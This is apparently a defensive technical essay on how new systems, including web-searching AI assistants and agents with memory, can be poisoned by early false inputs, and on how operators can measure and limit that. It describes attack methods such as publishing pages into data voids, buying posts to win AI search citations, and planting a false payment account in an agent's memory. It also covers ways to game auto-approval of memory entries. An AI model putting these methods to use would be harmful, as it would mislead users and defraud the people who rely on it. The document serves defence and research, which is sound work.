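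The best-known case in software involved no AI. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes to XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many Linux systems include. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that its only maintainer was too slow and urged him to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in February 2024, released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have let the attacker run commands on other people's servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor a month later after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer. The backdoor had not yet reached the stable versions of the major Linux distributions.

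The attacker known as Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust in the project behind xz Utils, an established compression tool. Anyone can start a new compression tool and control it from the first day, but nobody would have installed a new one on millions of servers. The people who trusted Jia Tan acted reasonably, because the earlier contributions were mostly useful. This is a single case of trust between people, though, so it is weak evidence of how often attackers of adaptive AI systems are this patient.

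### A cheap early attack or a costly late one

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability $p$, earns the attacker $v$ for each of the system's $N$ users, and costs $c$. The expected profit is

$$pvN - c$$

A hypothetical service has 1,000 users at launch and 100,000 two years later. The attacker earns 1 dollar per user, a fake account costs 5 dollars, and the attack always works. At launch, the attack requires 50 fake accounts. Two years later, it requires 5,000 if the fakes have to grow in proportion to honest inputs, as they do with average ratings, but still 50 if the number needed is constant, as it roughly is for backdoors.

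| Attack | Cost | Earnings | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | $250 | $1,000 | $750 |
| Two years later, fakes grow with honest inputs | $25,000 | $100,000 | $75,000 |
| Two years later, constant number of fakes | $250 | $100,000 | $99,750 |

In the first two rows, the attacker earns 4 dollars for every dollar spent, so the early attack is a hundred times cheaper but no better as an investment. An attacker with only 250 dollars has to attack at launch, but one with 25,000 dollars does better to wait, and can also see which new services succeed before spending anything. If the number of fakes is constant, even the poorer attacker should wait.

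A mature service may have better defences, which lower $p$. In the second row, the late attack remains more profitable than the launch attack until its chance of success falls below about 26 percent.

If an early attack lasts, the attacker also profits from users who join later, as might happen with a ranking that sustains itself or a memory that nobody deletes. If a fraction $s$ of the original effect remains after two years, the launch attack earns an extra $100{,}000s$ dollars. The launch attack is then more profitable than the late attack in the second row if $s$ exceeds about 74 percent, but $s$ would have to reach 99 percent for it to match the attack in the third row. An attacker with 250 dollars who can't afford the attack in the second row doesn't need to meet either threshold, since even 10 percent of the effect would bring in another 10,000 dollars.

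## When does the cold-start window close, and what reopens it?

The cold-start window lasts for as long as an attacker with a given budget can shift a system's behaviour by more than a stated amount. Suppose honest users supply $h$ inputs a day and an attacker can supply $B$ false ones all at once. If the attacker acts at the end of day $d$, the false inputs' share of the total is

$$\frac{B}{B + hd}$$

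With $h = 200$ and $B = 1{,}000$, the share is 83 percent on the first day and 33 percent on the tenth. It falls below 10 percent after day 45. For any limit $s$ on the attacker's share, the window closes after

$$d = \frac{B(1-s)}{hs}$$

days. To choose $s$, the operator has to decide how large a shift is acceptable. On a site that shows plain averages, fake 5-star ratings with a 10 percent share raise an honest average of 3 stars by 0.2. If the operator can accept that, the window closes after 45 days. If the most it can accept is 0.02 stars, the limit is 1 percent and the window stays open for 495 days.

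The formula assumes that every input has the same weight, that the system never forgets, and that the attacker's budget is fixed. A site that keeps only the last 30 days of ratings holds at most 6,000 honest ones, so the attacker's share never drops below 14 percent. If the attacker can instead add 50 fakes every day from launch, the share never drops below 20 percent. Honest traffic is also unlikely to be steady. A new service might get 20 honest inputs a day at first, and in that case the operator should replace $hd$ with the number of honest inputs received so far.

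### Age is a poor measure

The formula uses days only to count honest inputs, and only some of those inputs affect the decision under attack. If a shop ranks each product by its own ratings, $h$ should be the number of honest ratings that product receives per day. The table shows how long the attacker's share takes to fall below 10 percent.

| Honest ratings of the product | Attacker with 10 fakes | Attacker with 1,000 fakes |
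|---|---|---|
| 200 a day | Half a day | 45 days |
| 10 a day | 9 days | 900 days |
| 1 a week | 90 weeks | About 170 years |

A shop can therefore be well protected for its bestsellers while remaining highly vulnerable for a product that sells once a week. A recommender can be similarly vulnerable for a new film, and an assistant for a subject its user has never raised. In the extreme case of a backdoor with a rare trigger, $h$ is close to zero and the window may never close.

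### Data voids

Even a large, old search engine can be empty in places. Its state includes its index of web pages, and anyone can add to that index by publishing a page. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines data voids as search terms for which the relevant material is scarce, missing or deeply problematic.

Golebiewski and boyd give the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, which they describe as a Texas town of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page of results was mostly pages that weather, property and directory sites generate automatically for every town. Golebiewski and boyd judged that someone could fairly easily get a new page onto that first page. Bing had billions of other pages by then, but they offered no protection because they weren't about Harrold-Oklaunion.

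AI assistants that search the web have these gaps too, and the gaps are harder to notice because a user reads one fluent answer instead of a thin list of odd results. In early 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. He told Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours.

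A reporter at Business Insider then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest, and failed. Germain's main explanation is that other pages had already repeated his claim, including a few blog posts and his own BBC article, which said it was false. If he is right, the second false claim failed because the first had already filled the void. His explanation is a guess about one joke, but it fits the idea that an early false input can gain an advantage over later ones.

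### Testing the voids systematically

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, ran a much larger version of this test. They invented 56 claims, such as that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red, and published one web page about each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims in neutral, excited and skeptical tones. The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31 percent of the 504 answers. Only 27 percent of the answers that used the content included a warning or expressed doubt.

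Most answers left the page out, even though the invented claims faced almost no direct competition and a simple count would give the attacker a share of nearly 100 percent. This was largely because of where Guerra and colleagues had published the page. Pages on a website more than six years old appeared in 56 percent of answers, compared with 29 percent for pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google. Pages on new sites that they hadn't submitted never appeared, so the lack of competition gave the attacker no advantage there.

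Guerra and colleagues show that a single page can exploit a void. They did not compare voids with well-covered topics, so their results don't show how much protection existing pages would have given. They note that such a comparison is hard to make fairly, because success varied a lot even among voids.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) offer an imperfect comparison in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They published posts containing distinctive phrases and tracked them on ten AI search services. One set of posts described an invented concept, another took a position on an already widely discussed topic, and a third promoted an invented product. The table covers answers from the day a service first cited a post, during the first week.

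| Topic | Services that cited the posts | Answers citing a post | Answers repeating a distinctive phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Widely discussed opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The first and last rows suggest that existing material gives substantial protection. The middle row complicates this, because the product was as new as the concept, yet its distinctive phrases hardly ever reached the answers. Perhaps a question about what to buy brings in pages about rival products, so there is more existing material on the topic than there seems to be. Liu and colleagues say they can't isolate the cause because novelty, competition and the type of question changed together.

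The weights were also very unequal. In five matched comparisons, one article on a site the services often cited always appeared before its counterpart on a rarely cited site. Rarely cited sites needed at least 20 posts to get noticed, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog got no citation within a week. An operator who counted each post as one input would badly misjudge the influence of both attackers.

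Real propaganda also depends on local gaps. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots with claims from a network of Kremlin-linked websites. Only 5 percent of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 34 answers linked to the network. Of those 34, 14 responded to very specific questions from an earlier report and 20 to similarly narrow questions that the researchers wrote. The network had published in bulk, but the chatbots linked to its pages where mainstream outlets had written little. The audit used only 13 questions and can't rule out other explanations.

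### When honest material arrives too late

A void closes when enough reliable material appears, but most of the people it could mislead may have stopped searching by then. *The spike and the long tail* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) compared the timing of Google searches with that of news articles and Wikipedia edits. When a faulty app delayed the results of the 2020 Iowa caucuses, several news outlets addressed the claim of vote-rigging during the peak in searches or slightly before it. After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, the Washington Post and FactCheck.org corrected a false story about the killer hours or days after searches had died down, though some smaller outlets were quicker.

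EC and colleagues couldn't see which results people had received, so the publication times are only a rough guide. They also found that some gaps last for years because few people search for the term and few reporters see a reason to write about it. For an operator, a six-hour window in which a million people ask a question may matter more than a six-year window in which ten people do.

New honest material doesn't always protect an assistant's answers, either. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) reported that several AI models gave it misinformation about false claims both before and after it published articles on those claims. An honest page helps only if the assistant finds it and gives it enough weight.

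### What reopens the window

After two years, the service in the first example has 146,000 honest inputs, so an attacker's 1,000 false ones make up 0.7 percent of the total. Anything that removes the honest inputs, or makes them irrelevant to the question at hand, can raise that share again.

A sudden event can make old data irrelevant within minutes. Golebiewski and boyd recount that hardly anyone searched for "Sutherland Springs" before the shooting there. When searches surged, people on Twitter and Reddit set out to link the town and the killer with Antifa, a left-wing movement, because they knew there was little good material about either. They got the claim into search results and search suggestions, and within hours a Newsweek headline repeated it, attributing it to far-right media. The older pages about the town were still online but didn't identify the killer. Guerra and colleagues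 similarly found that, among their five kinds of void, false claims attached to recent events had the best odds of success.

New wording can also reopen the window, without any event. Guerra and colleagues renamed informed consent, a very well-covered subject, the "Procedural Risk Acknowledgment Protocol", and six of nine answers cited their one page on the invented term. Golebiewski and boyd describe a real case involving the search phrase "black on white crime". A white supremacist who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015 wrote in his manifesto that searching for the phrase had led him to racist websites. News coverage then gave search engines better material for that phrase, and white nationalists moved to a different one.

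The window can also reopen when old data expires. When a term falls out of use, people stop writing about it, and a search engine that favours recent pages may rank a new false page highly. Guerra and colleagues wrote a page that attached the word "dropsy", an old name for swelling caused by fluid, to the marketing of low-salt meal kits, and six of nine answers cited it. Similarly, a shop that discards ratings after a year reopens the window for any product that nobody has rated in that time.

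A system that launches in another country or language can start without most of the protection it has accumulated elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese and English AI search services drew on largely separate sets of websites. About 96 percent of the sites that Alibaba's Qwen cited had Chinese titles, while about 76 percent of those that ChatGPT cited had English ones. A false claim that dozens of English pages refute may therefore go unchallenged in Chinese. If the service in the first example launched in a new language, used only inputs in that language, and received 10 honest inputs a day, it would take 900 days for the attacker's share to fall below 10 percent.

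Shopping advice provides some evidence of this. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes tests by the company Podqi on about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky shopping sites in 15 percent of its answers, ChatGPT in 8 percent and Gemini in 4 percent. The problem seemed worst for smaller brands, and worse for questions about a brand's regional websites than for other questions. Both patterns could arise if chatbots had less genuine material to find in those cases, but the tests didn't measure how much there was.

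Resetting an AI agent's memory is a sensible response to an attack because it removes the planted entries. But it also removes the legitimate ones, leaving the memory empty for any later attack, and in the MemoryDojo experiments an empty memory was easier to poison.

Moving to a new memory system could reopen the window even if every entry survives the move. If the old system matched keywords and the new one compares meanings, honest entries that used to rank above a planted one might no longer do so. The import could also give every entry the same new date. In a system that favours recent memories, a planted entry from two years ago would then look as recent as last week's notes. These dangers follow from how retrieval works, and their size would depend on the two systems.

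Deleting false material has a similar drawback. Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad pages won't fix a data void, because new ones can easily replace them unless somebody supplies better content. Deletion may also be slow to take effect. When Liu and colleagues took down all their posts after day 11 of a test, citations fell, but ByteDance's Doubao still cited the deleted posts about the invented concept on days 12 to 15.

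### Measuring the window with test inputs

An operator can avoid many of the formula's assumptions by measuring the window directly. It would copy the system, add a known number of harmless test inputs on one topic, and record how far the copy's behaviour on that topic moves. Let $f_j$ be the system's output on topic $j$, such as a product's score or the share of answers that repeat an invented fact. If $S_d$ is the system's state on day $d$, the shift that $k$ test inputs cause is

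$$\Delta_j(k,d) = \left| f_j(S_d + k\ \text{test inputs}) - f_j(S_d) \right|$$

The window for topic $j$ is closed on day $d$ if $\Delta_j(B,d)$ is below the operator's limit. Repeating the test on different topics and dates shows which windows are still open and whether any have reopened.

If the system uses a plain average, ten test ratings of 5 stars should raise a product with 40 honest ratings averaging 3 stars by 0.4 stars. If the rating in the test copy rises by a full star, the system is giving the new ratings extra weight, perhaps because it favours recent ones.

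The operator should try several values of $k$, because the effect need not grow in proportion to $k$. When Liu and colleagues published between 1 and 20 articles about invented topics on the Chinese site Sohu, citations rose from 24 to 128, about a fivefold increase for 20 times as many articles. Each topic had a different number of articles, so the topics may explain some of the difference. The operator could use the same topic and starting state for every test on a copy.

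It also needs a realistic value for $B$, which prices can help estimate. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing service 14 dollars to promote an invented research topic. Within 28 minutes the service had put 13 posts on five websites, and within another hour Doubao had cited one of them and repeated its invented terms. At that rate, 1,000 dollars would buy more than 900 posts.

AI answers vary from run to run, so the operator needs many answers from an untouched copy for comparison. The test inputs should go through the same filters as anyone else's, and some should imitate a skilled attacker, since text tailored to the system can work far better than ordinary text. Tests on copies will miss some lasting damage because copies have no real customers. For example, they can't show whether a fake rating would put a book on the front page and attract genuine buyers.

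Researchers have published parts of such a measurement. Liu and colleagues tested live services from outside, where they could not copy or freeze the state, but they did check beforehand how empty each topic was by counting how many of the ten services could already give specific information about it. The MemoryDojo experiments, Zang and colleagues' memory tests, and Souly and colleagues' tests of one model at three ages add separate points on the curve, but none of these studies follows a deployed product topic by topic from its launch. An operator that has kept dated backups could do this later by restoring the launch-day copy and running the same test on both that copy and today's.

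## What limits early influence, and what does it cost?

Besides waiting for honest inputs, an operator that finds its new system easy to shift can seed it, which means giving it some state before launch so that the first inputs have less influence. The seed might be a prior, a set of checked memories, or data from an earlier system.

A prior directly adds weight that limits the influence of early inputs. Checked memories protect an AI agent mainly if they cover the subjects an attacker is likely to target. Data from an earlier system can provide both weight and relevance if the new system has similar users and tasks.

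Seeding an agent's memory with some harmless entries does seem to protect it. Sunil and colleagues' hospital agent and the five memory systems Yang and colleagues tested were all harder to poison when they started with such entries.

Useful seed entries take work to produce, though. Entries about the patient under attack seem to have protected the hospital agent most, but Sunil and colleagues had to write the queries for them by hand to match real records in the database. An operator could do this for a few likely targets, but not for every patient a hospital might admit. An attack can also damage the seed. In Yang and colleagues' tests, poisoning made agents that used A-MEM, Graphiti or Mem0 worse at recalling the harmless conversations they had started with.

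### Wrong seeds and poisoned seeds

Suppose a shop's prior counts as $m$ ratings and its mean is $e$ stars away from what honest buyers think of a product. After $n$ honest ratings, the remaining error is

$$\frac{em}{m+n}$$

If the prior counts as 20 ratings of 4 stars and readers would rate a book 2 stars, the site still shows 3 stars after 20 honest ratings. Bringing the score down to 2.1 takes 380 honest ratings, or 3,800 if the prior is worth 200 ratings. The operator can limit this delay by dropping the prior once a product has enough honest ratings of its own.

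An attacker can act before launch by getting false data into the seed. Suppose a shop imports 50 ratings of a product from an older marketplace, and 25 of them are fake 5-star ratings among honest 3s. The product starts at 4 stars, and it takes 450 more honest 3s to bring it down to 3.1. In a plain average, the same 25 fakes would have the same effect if they arrived on opening day. The greater danger is that later checks may skip the imported ratings because the operator has marked them all as trustworthy.

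Imports can also lose information that would help an operator find the bad entries. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for agents' memories because each memory system now stores them differently. Moving memories between systems takes a purpose-built converter, and any fields the new system can't store are lost. If one of those fields records each entry's source, the operator can no longer tell what users wrote from what the agent copied from a web page.

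### Letting raters earn their influence

An operator can reduce the weight of people it doesn't know instead of adding weight to the system. Resnick and Sami describe an algorithm for this, the Influence Limiter, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008). It uses an idea from prediction markets, in which traders bet on future events and make money only if they move the market's forecast closer to the truth.

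The algorithm works on predictions for one target user, or for a group of users who get the same recommendations. Suppose a news site predicts the probability that a reader will like an article, and measures its error as the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if the reader likes the article and 0 otherwise. The prediction is 0.5 when another user, Ana, rates the article highly. If the site did not limit Ana's influence, her rating would move the prediction to 0.9.

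In a simplified version of the algorithm, Ana's reputation $R$ sets how much of that distance the prediction moves. If $q$ is the prediction before her rating and $p$ is where her rating would take it, the new prediction is

$$q' = q + \min(1, R)\,(p - q)$$

With a reputation of 0.01, Ana moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.504. The site then waits for the reader to rate the article. If the reader likes it, Ana has reduced the error from 0.25 to about 0.246, and the site adds the difference to her reputation, which rises to 0.014. If the reader dislikes it, Ana has increased the error by about the same amount, and her reputation falls to 0.006.

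Every rater starts with a reputation of $c/n$, where $n is the number of fake identities the operator wants to withstand and $c$ is the total damage it will accept. Moving the prediction a fraction $R$ of the way can raise the squared error by at most $R$, so no rater can lose more reputation than they have. The harm a rater does can therefore exceed the good they have done by at most $c/n$, and $n$ fakes together can do at most $c$ of net damage. A value of $c = 1$ equals the squared error of one worst-possible prediction.

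This holds however few raters are honest, whereas a median needs an honest majority. Fake raters also gain nothing by copying good ratings, because the first rating has already moved the prediction and a copy doesn't improve it further. The drawback is that the first person to report something gets most of the credit, which could encourage people to race to report public information.

An attacker can build a reputation with accurate ratings and then use it to give false ones influence, but the accurate ratings must first have improved the predictions by nearly as much as the false ones will worsen them. Resnick and Sami's method limits the net damage over all items, not the damage to any single item. A seller might therefore be willing to help a reader choose among a hundred obscure articles in order to make one misleading recommendation of an expensive product.

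### What the Influence Limiter costs

The algorithm also limits the influence of honest newcomers. Suppose Ana keeps meeting articles with a prediction of 0.5, her rating always points to 0.9, and the reader always agrees with her. At first, her reputation grows by about 40 percent each time. If the operator has set $c = 1$ and $n = 100$, she reaches full influence after 15 articles. If the operator wants to withstand 10,000 fakes instead, she needs 29.

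Withstanding a hundred times as many fakes thus only about doubles her wait. Resnick and Sami prove that the total information the algorithm discards from an honest rater is at most on the order of

$$\log\frac{n}{c}$$

however many items that person rates.

They also prove that no other method can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case. The proof uses attackers who rate at random. If 1,000 fakes guess whether a reader will like each article, with an even chance of being right, about one of them will have a perfect record after ten articles. Among a million fakes, about one will still have a perfect record after 20. Until a newcomer has rated many items, the system can't distinguish an informed person from a lucky guesser, so it has to limit the influence of both.

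If the number of fake raters is unlimited, at least one will build a perfect record of any given length by guessing. The only safe system would then ignore honest raters forever, which would make it useless. An operator that wants to learn from strangers' ratings therefore has to limit how many identities one party can create, because the algorithm can't.

Limiting early influence mainly reduces the effect of a rater's first few ratings. This makes little difference for someone who rates 500 articles, but the system may ignore almost everything from someone who rates five. The problem is widespread at launch, when every rater is new. With $c/n$ at 0.01, a hundred honest newcomers who all agreed about an article would move its prediction 63 percent of the way toward their rating, less than one fully trusted rater could alone.

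### Delayed effects and missing feedback

The guarantee counts only the immediate effect of each rating. In many recommenders, a false rating also changes how the system processes later ones, for example by making the wrong people look similar. Resnick and Sami think this is a greater danger in recommenders than in markets, because the algorithms are well known and an attacker can easily work out the later effects.

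*Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets* (Kutty and Sami, 2011) covers such attacks for a broad family of statistical problems. It shows that if the system's prior is accurate, an attacker does at least as well by reporting after the honest participants as before them, so going first gives no advantage. But the guarantee also requires the system to learn each item's true quality afterwards, not just how one person reacted to it. A new system is unlikely to have either an accurate prior or that much feedback.

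Even the original algorithm can't score a rating until the target user goes on to rate items. A new user has rated nothing, so nobody has earned any influence over that user's recommendations, and on a new site this is true of every user.

Feedback can stay missing on an older site too, since people rarely open articles the site expects them to dislike. If fakes push a good article down, the reader may never see it, so the fakes may never lose reputation. Kutty and Sami's earlier paper, *A Prediction Market Approach to Learning with Sequential Advice* (2010), addresses this with an algorithm that takes a small random share $\varepsilon$ of the items and raises any low predictions among them just enough for the reader to look, much as a bandit algorithm keeps exploring.

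This means that the reader sees some articles that are probably poor, and honest raters gain influence more slowly. Each rater starts with a reputation of $e^{-\lambda}$, where the operator picks $\lambda$, and their influence is only $\varepsilon$ times their reputation. The guaranteed growth of an honest rater's reputation is reduced by $2\lambda/\varepsilon$, which doubles if the site tests 2 percent of articles instead of 4 percent.

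A recommender can also limit manipulation without keeping a record of each rater. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) show that common nearest-neighbour algorithms can be highly susceptible to manipulation, while linear and asymptotically linear algorithms are relatively robust. Yan and Van Roy's limit on how far fake ratings can distort a user's predictions tightens as that user rates more products, so new users again get the least protection.

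### Filters on what an agent stores

Nobody rates each entry in an agent's memory after it is stored, so an operator may prefer to check entries beforehand. Sunil and colleagues built a filter for their hospital agent that does this. It gave each entry a trust score between 0 and 1, based on whether the agent's code looked safe and was relevant to the question, and whether the answer matched the known correct one. It lowered the score for suspicious wording such as "Refer X to Y", and stored only entries with high scores.

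The test of the filter used 101 malicious queries, with the same language model as both the agent and the judge. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidate entries that reached it, including harmless ones, so nothing entered the memory. The highest score was 0.4. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the filter accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those accepted were malicious.

Sunil and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold more carefully, but this wouldn't have helped with Gemini. Every accepted entry had a perfect score of 1.0 and every rejected one scored 0.4 or less, so any threshold between those values would have given the same result. The malicious entries came with plausible justifications, and the model gave them the top score. Their suggestion to check such claims against a source the attacker can't influence seems more promising. For example, if one patient's records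 have supposedly moved to another patient's number, the system can check the hospital's database.

An over-strict filter prolongs the cold start, because it keeps out the honest inputs that would compete with a false one. In a system that averages its inputs, a filter that accepts a fraction $a$ of the honest inputs and $b$ of the false ones multiplies the time until the cold-start window closes by $b/a$. If the window would close after 45 days without a filter, a filter that accepts half the honest inputs and a tenth of the false ones shortens this to 9 days. One that accepts a tenth of the honest inputs and half the false ones lengthens it to 225 days, and one that accepts a tenth of both leaves it at 45.

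An agent has a similar problem, even though it doesn't average its memories. If a filter keeps the memory empty for months and then lets one well-worded malicious entry through, there are no other entries to offset its influence.

Sunil and colleagues' design also lowers the trust score of stored entries as they age, on the theory that old information is more likely to be outdated or corrupt. Their tests were too short to show whether this helps. It could easily backfire on an operator that has seeded the memory, because the seed entries are the oldest and would lose trust first.

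Agents without a special filter reject few attacks at the writing stage. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested 310 attacks on 24 combinations of memory system, agent software and language model. On average, 84 percent of the attacks got through the writing stage and 76 percent got as far as recall. The largest drop, to 54 percent, came when the agent decided whether to rely on what it had recalled. About 50 percent went on to cause the intended harm. An advantage of adding a check at the point of decision is that it would leave honest entries in the memory.

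### Approval, quarantine and source records

Munirathinam's memorywire can quarantine proposed entries to an agent's memory. It shows a human reviewer how an entry would change the memory, and searches ignore the entry until the reviewer accepts it. The feature is off by default, and Munirathinam hasn't yet tested it with outside reviewers.

Approval takes time when the agent most needs new memories. If an agent proposes 60 entries on its first day and each takes 20 seconds to check, the reviewer needs 20 minutes, and the agent can't use the entries until the reviewer approves them. An optional setting saves effort by automatically accepting the kinds of entry that the reviewer has always approved. An attacker could exploit this by submitting harmless entries of one kind until the setting accepts that kind automatically, then submitting a harmful one.

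Checks before storage will miss some attacks, so the operator also needs a way to repair the memory afterwards. If the system records each entry's source, the operator can remove everything from a source it no longer trusts. Munirathinam's recovery tool does this and can restore the deleted entries if the operator made a mistake. It also quarantines entries from trusted sources if they look like instructions, so that a person can check them.

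Munirathinam tested seven recovery procedures on a memory containing 30 malicious entries of five kinds. The score was

$$RC = \frac{2 \cdot ER \cdot UR}{ER + UR} \times RR$$

where $ER$ measures how much of the poison the procedure removed, $UR$ how much of the memory's usefulness it kept, and $RR$ how well it stopped the poison from coming back. Doing nothing scores zero because $ER$ is zero, and wiping the memory scores zero because $UR$ is zero.

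Removing entries by source scored highest, at 0.64, and cleared four of the five kinds of entry, including malicious procedures and dormant entries. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because they search for signs such as leaked passwords and known attack phrases, while these entries were plausible false statements. Munirathinam designed both the tool and the test, and 30 entries is a small sample, so the large gap between the scores is more informative than their exact values.

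In the remaining kind of entry, a malicious instruction sits inside an otherwise legitimate memory from a trusted source. None of the automatic procedures could remove these entries without destroying useful memories. For example, a note might correctly record that a supplier's invoices are due on the 15th but add that payments should go to a new account. Deleting the note would also delete the due date, so the recovery tool leaves the decision to a person. *MemSecBench* similarly found that the main difficulty in selective repair was keeping harmless memories intact.

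This is especially bad for seeding. The operator has declared the seed a trusted source, so a search by source won't pick out a malicious instruction inside it. If the operator stops trusting the seed and deletes all of it, the agent's memory is empty again.

Source records are also less useful if nobody can see which memories the agent used. Leong (2026) points out in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* that some software adds memories to the agent's input without logging that it did, so investigators can't trace a harmful action to the memory behind it from a log of the agent's actions alone.

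A newer method is meant to repair an agent's memory without relying on sources. In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) slightly disturb the agent's memories, suppress entries that respond abnormally, and strengthen the others. They report that this cut the success of backdoor attacks by more than 95 percent and kept the agent useful for ordinary work. The method may work less well on a new agent, which has few ordinary entries to show what a normal response looks like.

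### Rollback

An operator can instead restore a copy of the system from before the attack. This works for model weights as well as for memories, and the operator only has to know when the attack began, not which inputs were false. But it throws away every honest input received since then.

Suppose an attacker plants an entry on day 3 and the operator finds it on day 200. The last clean copy contains two days of data, so a rollback loses almost everything. If the attacker had planted the same entry on day 198, a rollback would lose only the last few days. Rollback therefore loses the most data when the attack happens at launch, unless the operator finds it quickly.

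An operator that has kept its inputs and a record of their sources can reduce the loss by restoring the clean copy and then adding back the later inputs from sources the operator still trusts. This is fairly easy for a table of ratings, but a model has to repeat its training on those inputs, which may take a lot of computing time.

### Watching newcomers before judging them

In federated learning, participants train a model together, and the server can look for malicious ones by monitoring whether their contributions improve. It may misjudge participants at first because they have little track record. *On the Initial Behavior Monitoring Issues in Federated Learning* (Al Mallah, Badu-Marfo and Farooq, 2021) tested whether the server should wait before removing anyone.

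Ten participants trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, and the malicious ones sent random numbers instead of real updates. In every round, the server tested each participant's model on a small set of images of its own. It removed participants whose error didn't fall over time. The table shows the shared model's accuracy after 58 rounds, depending on when the server started removing participants.

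| Attack | No removal | From the start | From round 10 | From round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Honest at first, malicious later | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Switching at random | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

Waiting ten rounds before removing participants gave the best result against all three attacks. Against the constant attack, removing participants from the start was slightly worse than removing nobody, presumably because the server removed honest ones whose models hadn't settled yet. Waiting 40 rounds gave the attackers too much time. In a second set of tests, on small colour photographs, waiting ten rounds was better than starting at once against two of the attacks and made no difference against the third.

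The malicious updates in these tests were very crude, and a careful attacker would be harder to spot. The server also counted everyone's updates during the observation period, so the period prevented hasty removals but gave no protection while it lasted. All ten participants started together, so the tests don't show how long a server should monitor a newcomer to a mature model.

The server could leave a newcomer's updates out of the shared model until the observation period ends. A system with a thousand established participants loses little by ignoring one newcomer for ten rounds. But on the first day every participant is a newcomer, and a server that ignored them all would have no updates to train the model on.

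### Places reserved for strangers

If a network deals only with members who have good reputations, newcomers never get the chance to earn one. In *Sustainable Cooperation in Peer-To-Peer Networks*, Nasrulin, Chotkan and Pouwelse (2023) solve this by having each member exchange data with a fixed number of partners, who change every round. Most of the places go to members with good reputations, but some are reserved for members with none.

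Nasrulin and colleagues simulated the Bitcoin network with some selfish members, who passed on only part of the data they received. These members delayed each transaction by an average of 400 milliseconds. When every member had places for 125 partners and reserved 100 of them for those with good reputations, the delay fell to 20 milliseconds, even though the other 25 were open to strangers.

Reserving a fixed share of places for unknown members limits their total influence, however many of them are fake. If nine out of ten strangers are fakes, they get about 22 of the 25 open places, or 18 percent of all 125. Even a million more fakes could not push this above 20 percent. However, the fakes crowd honest newcomers out of the places meant for them.

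The limit applies to each round, so the harm can continue as long as the attacker keeps sending new fakes. The Influence Limiter caps the total harm instead, but only for the number of fakes the operator planned for.

Earning a reputation can also take a long time. Nasrulin and colleagues added their scoring method to Tribler, a file-sharing program, and collected a year of data on 27,259 users. The median user had dealt with only one other user. On average, a user's software could rank only 600 to 1,000 others, or 2 to 4 percent of the network.

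A new member doesn't know anyone's reputation, so it opens all its places to strangers at first and reserves more for reputable partners later. If nine out of ten strangers are fakes, about 112 of its 125 partners will be fake during this period. This problem affects only the few new members in an established network, but it affects every member of a new network at once.

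## What does a staged rollout protect?

Opening a new network to everyone at once exposes all its members while they are still strangers to one another. An operator may therefore prefer a staged rollout, in which each step admits more users or gives the system more powers. The operator can also stage how much money or data is at risk and whether the system learns from its users.

Suppose a company launches an assistant that reads suppliers' emails and pays invoices. An attacker emails the assistant a false bank account for a supplier so that it will remember the account. If only one department has the assistant, the attacker has fewer victims, but the attack works just as well on that department. If the assistant can draft payments but not send them, an employee may notice the wrong account. If it can pay at most 100 dollars at a time, the attacker gets little from each false payment. If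 it can't yet store anything from emails, it won't remember the false account.

Only switching off learning prevents the poisoning. The other limits reduce the harm while they are in force, but a planted memory can still be there when the operator lifts them.

### Fewer users, same share

Suppose 10,000 honest people and 100 attackers want to join a new service, and each will send one input. If the operator admits everyone, the attackers supply about 1 percent of the inputs. If the operator instead admits a random 1 percent of the applicants, the attackers' share is still about 1 percent on average, or one attacker for every 100 honest people. But the share varies more with a sample this small, and about 8 percent of such samples would contain three or more attackers, at least tripling their share.

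Admitting users to the pilot in order of arrival is worse than choosing them at random, because attackers may be keener than others to join early. If 100 honest people and all 100 attackers join, the attackers have half the influence. Random selection prevents this only if the attackers can't flood the waiting list. If they add 9,900 fake names, about half of a random sample would be fake.

A small pilot also collects honest inputs slowly. In the earlier example, a service with 200 honest inputs a day took 45 days to bring an attacker's 1,000 false inputs below 10 percent of the total. A pilot with 1 percent of the users would get two honest inputs a day and need more than 12 years. If the pilot also cuts the attacker's budget by the same proportion, to 10 inputs, the wait is again 45 days, no shorter than with a full launch.

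A small pilot protects the people outside it. If a flaw lets attackers read private messages, it's much better to discover this with 100 users than with 10,000, because no later fix can make the messages private again. Anthropic released memory for its assistant Claude to business customers in September 2025 and to individual subscribers from October. Releasing a feature by subscription plan limits how many people a flaw can affect, but it doesn't make any one user's empty memory harder to poison.

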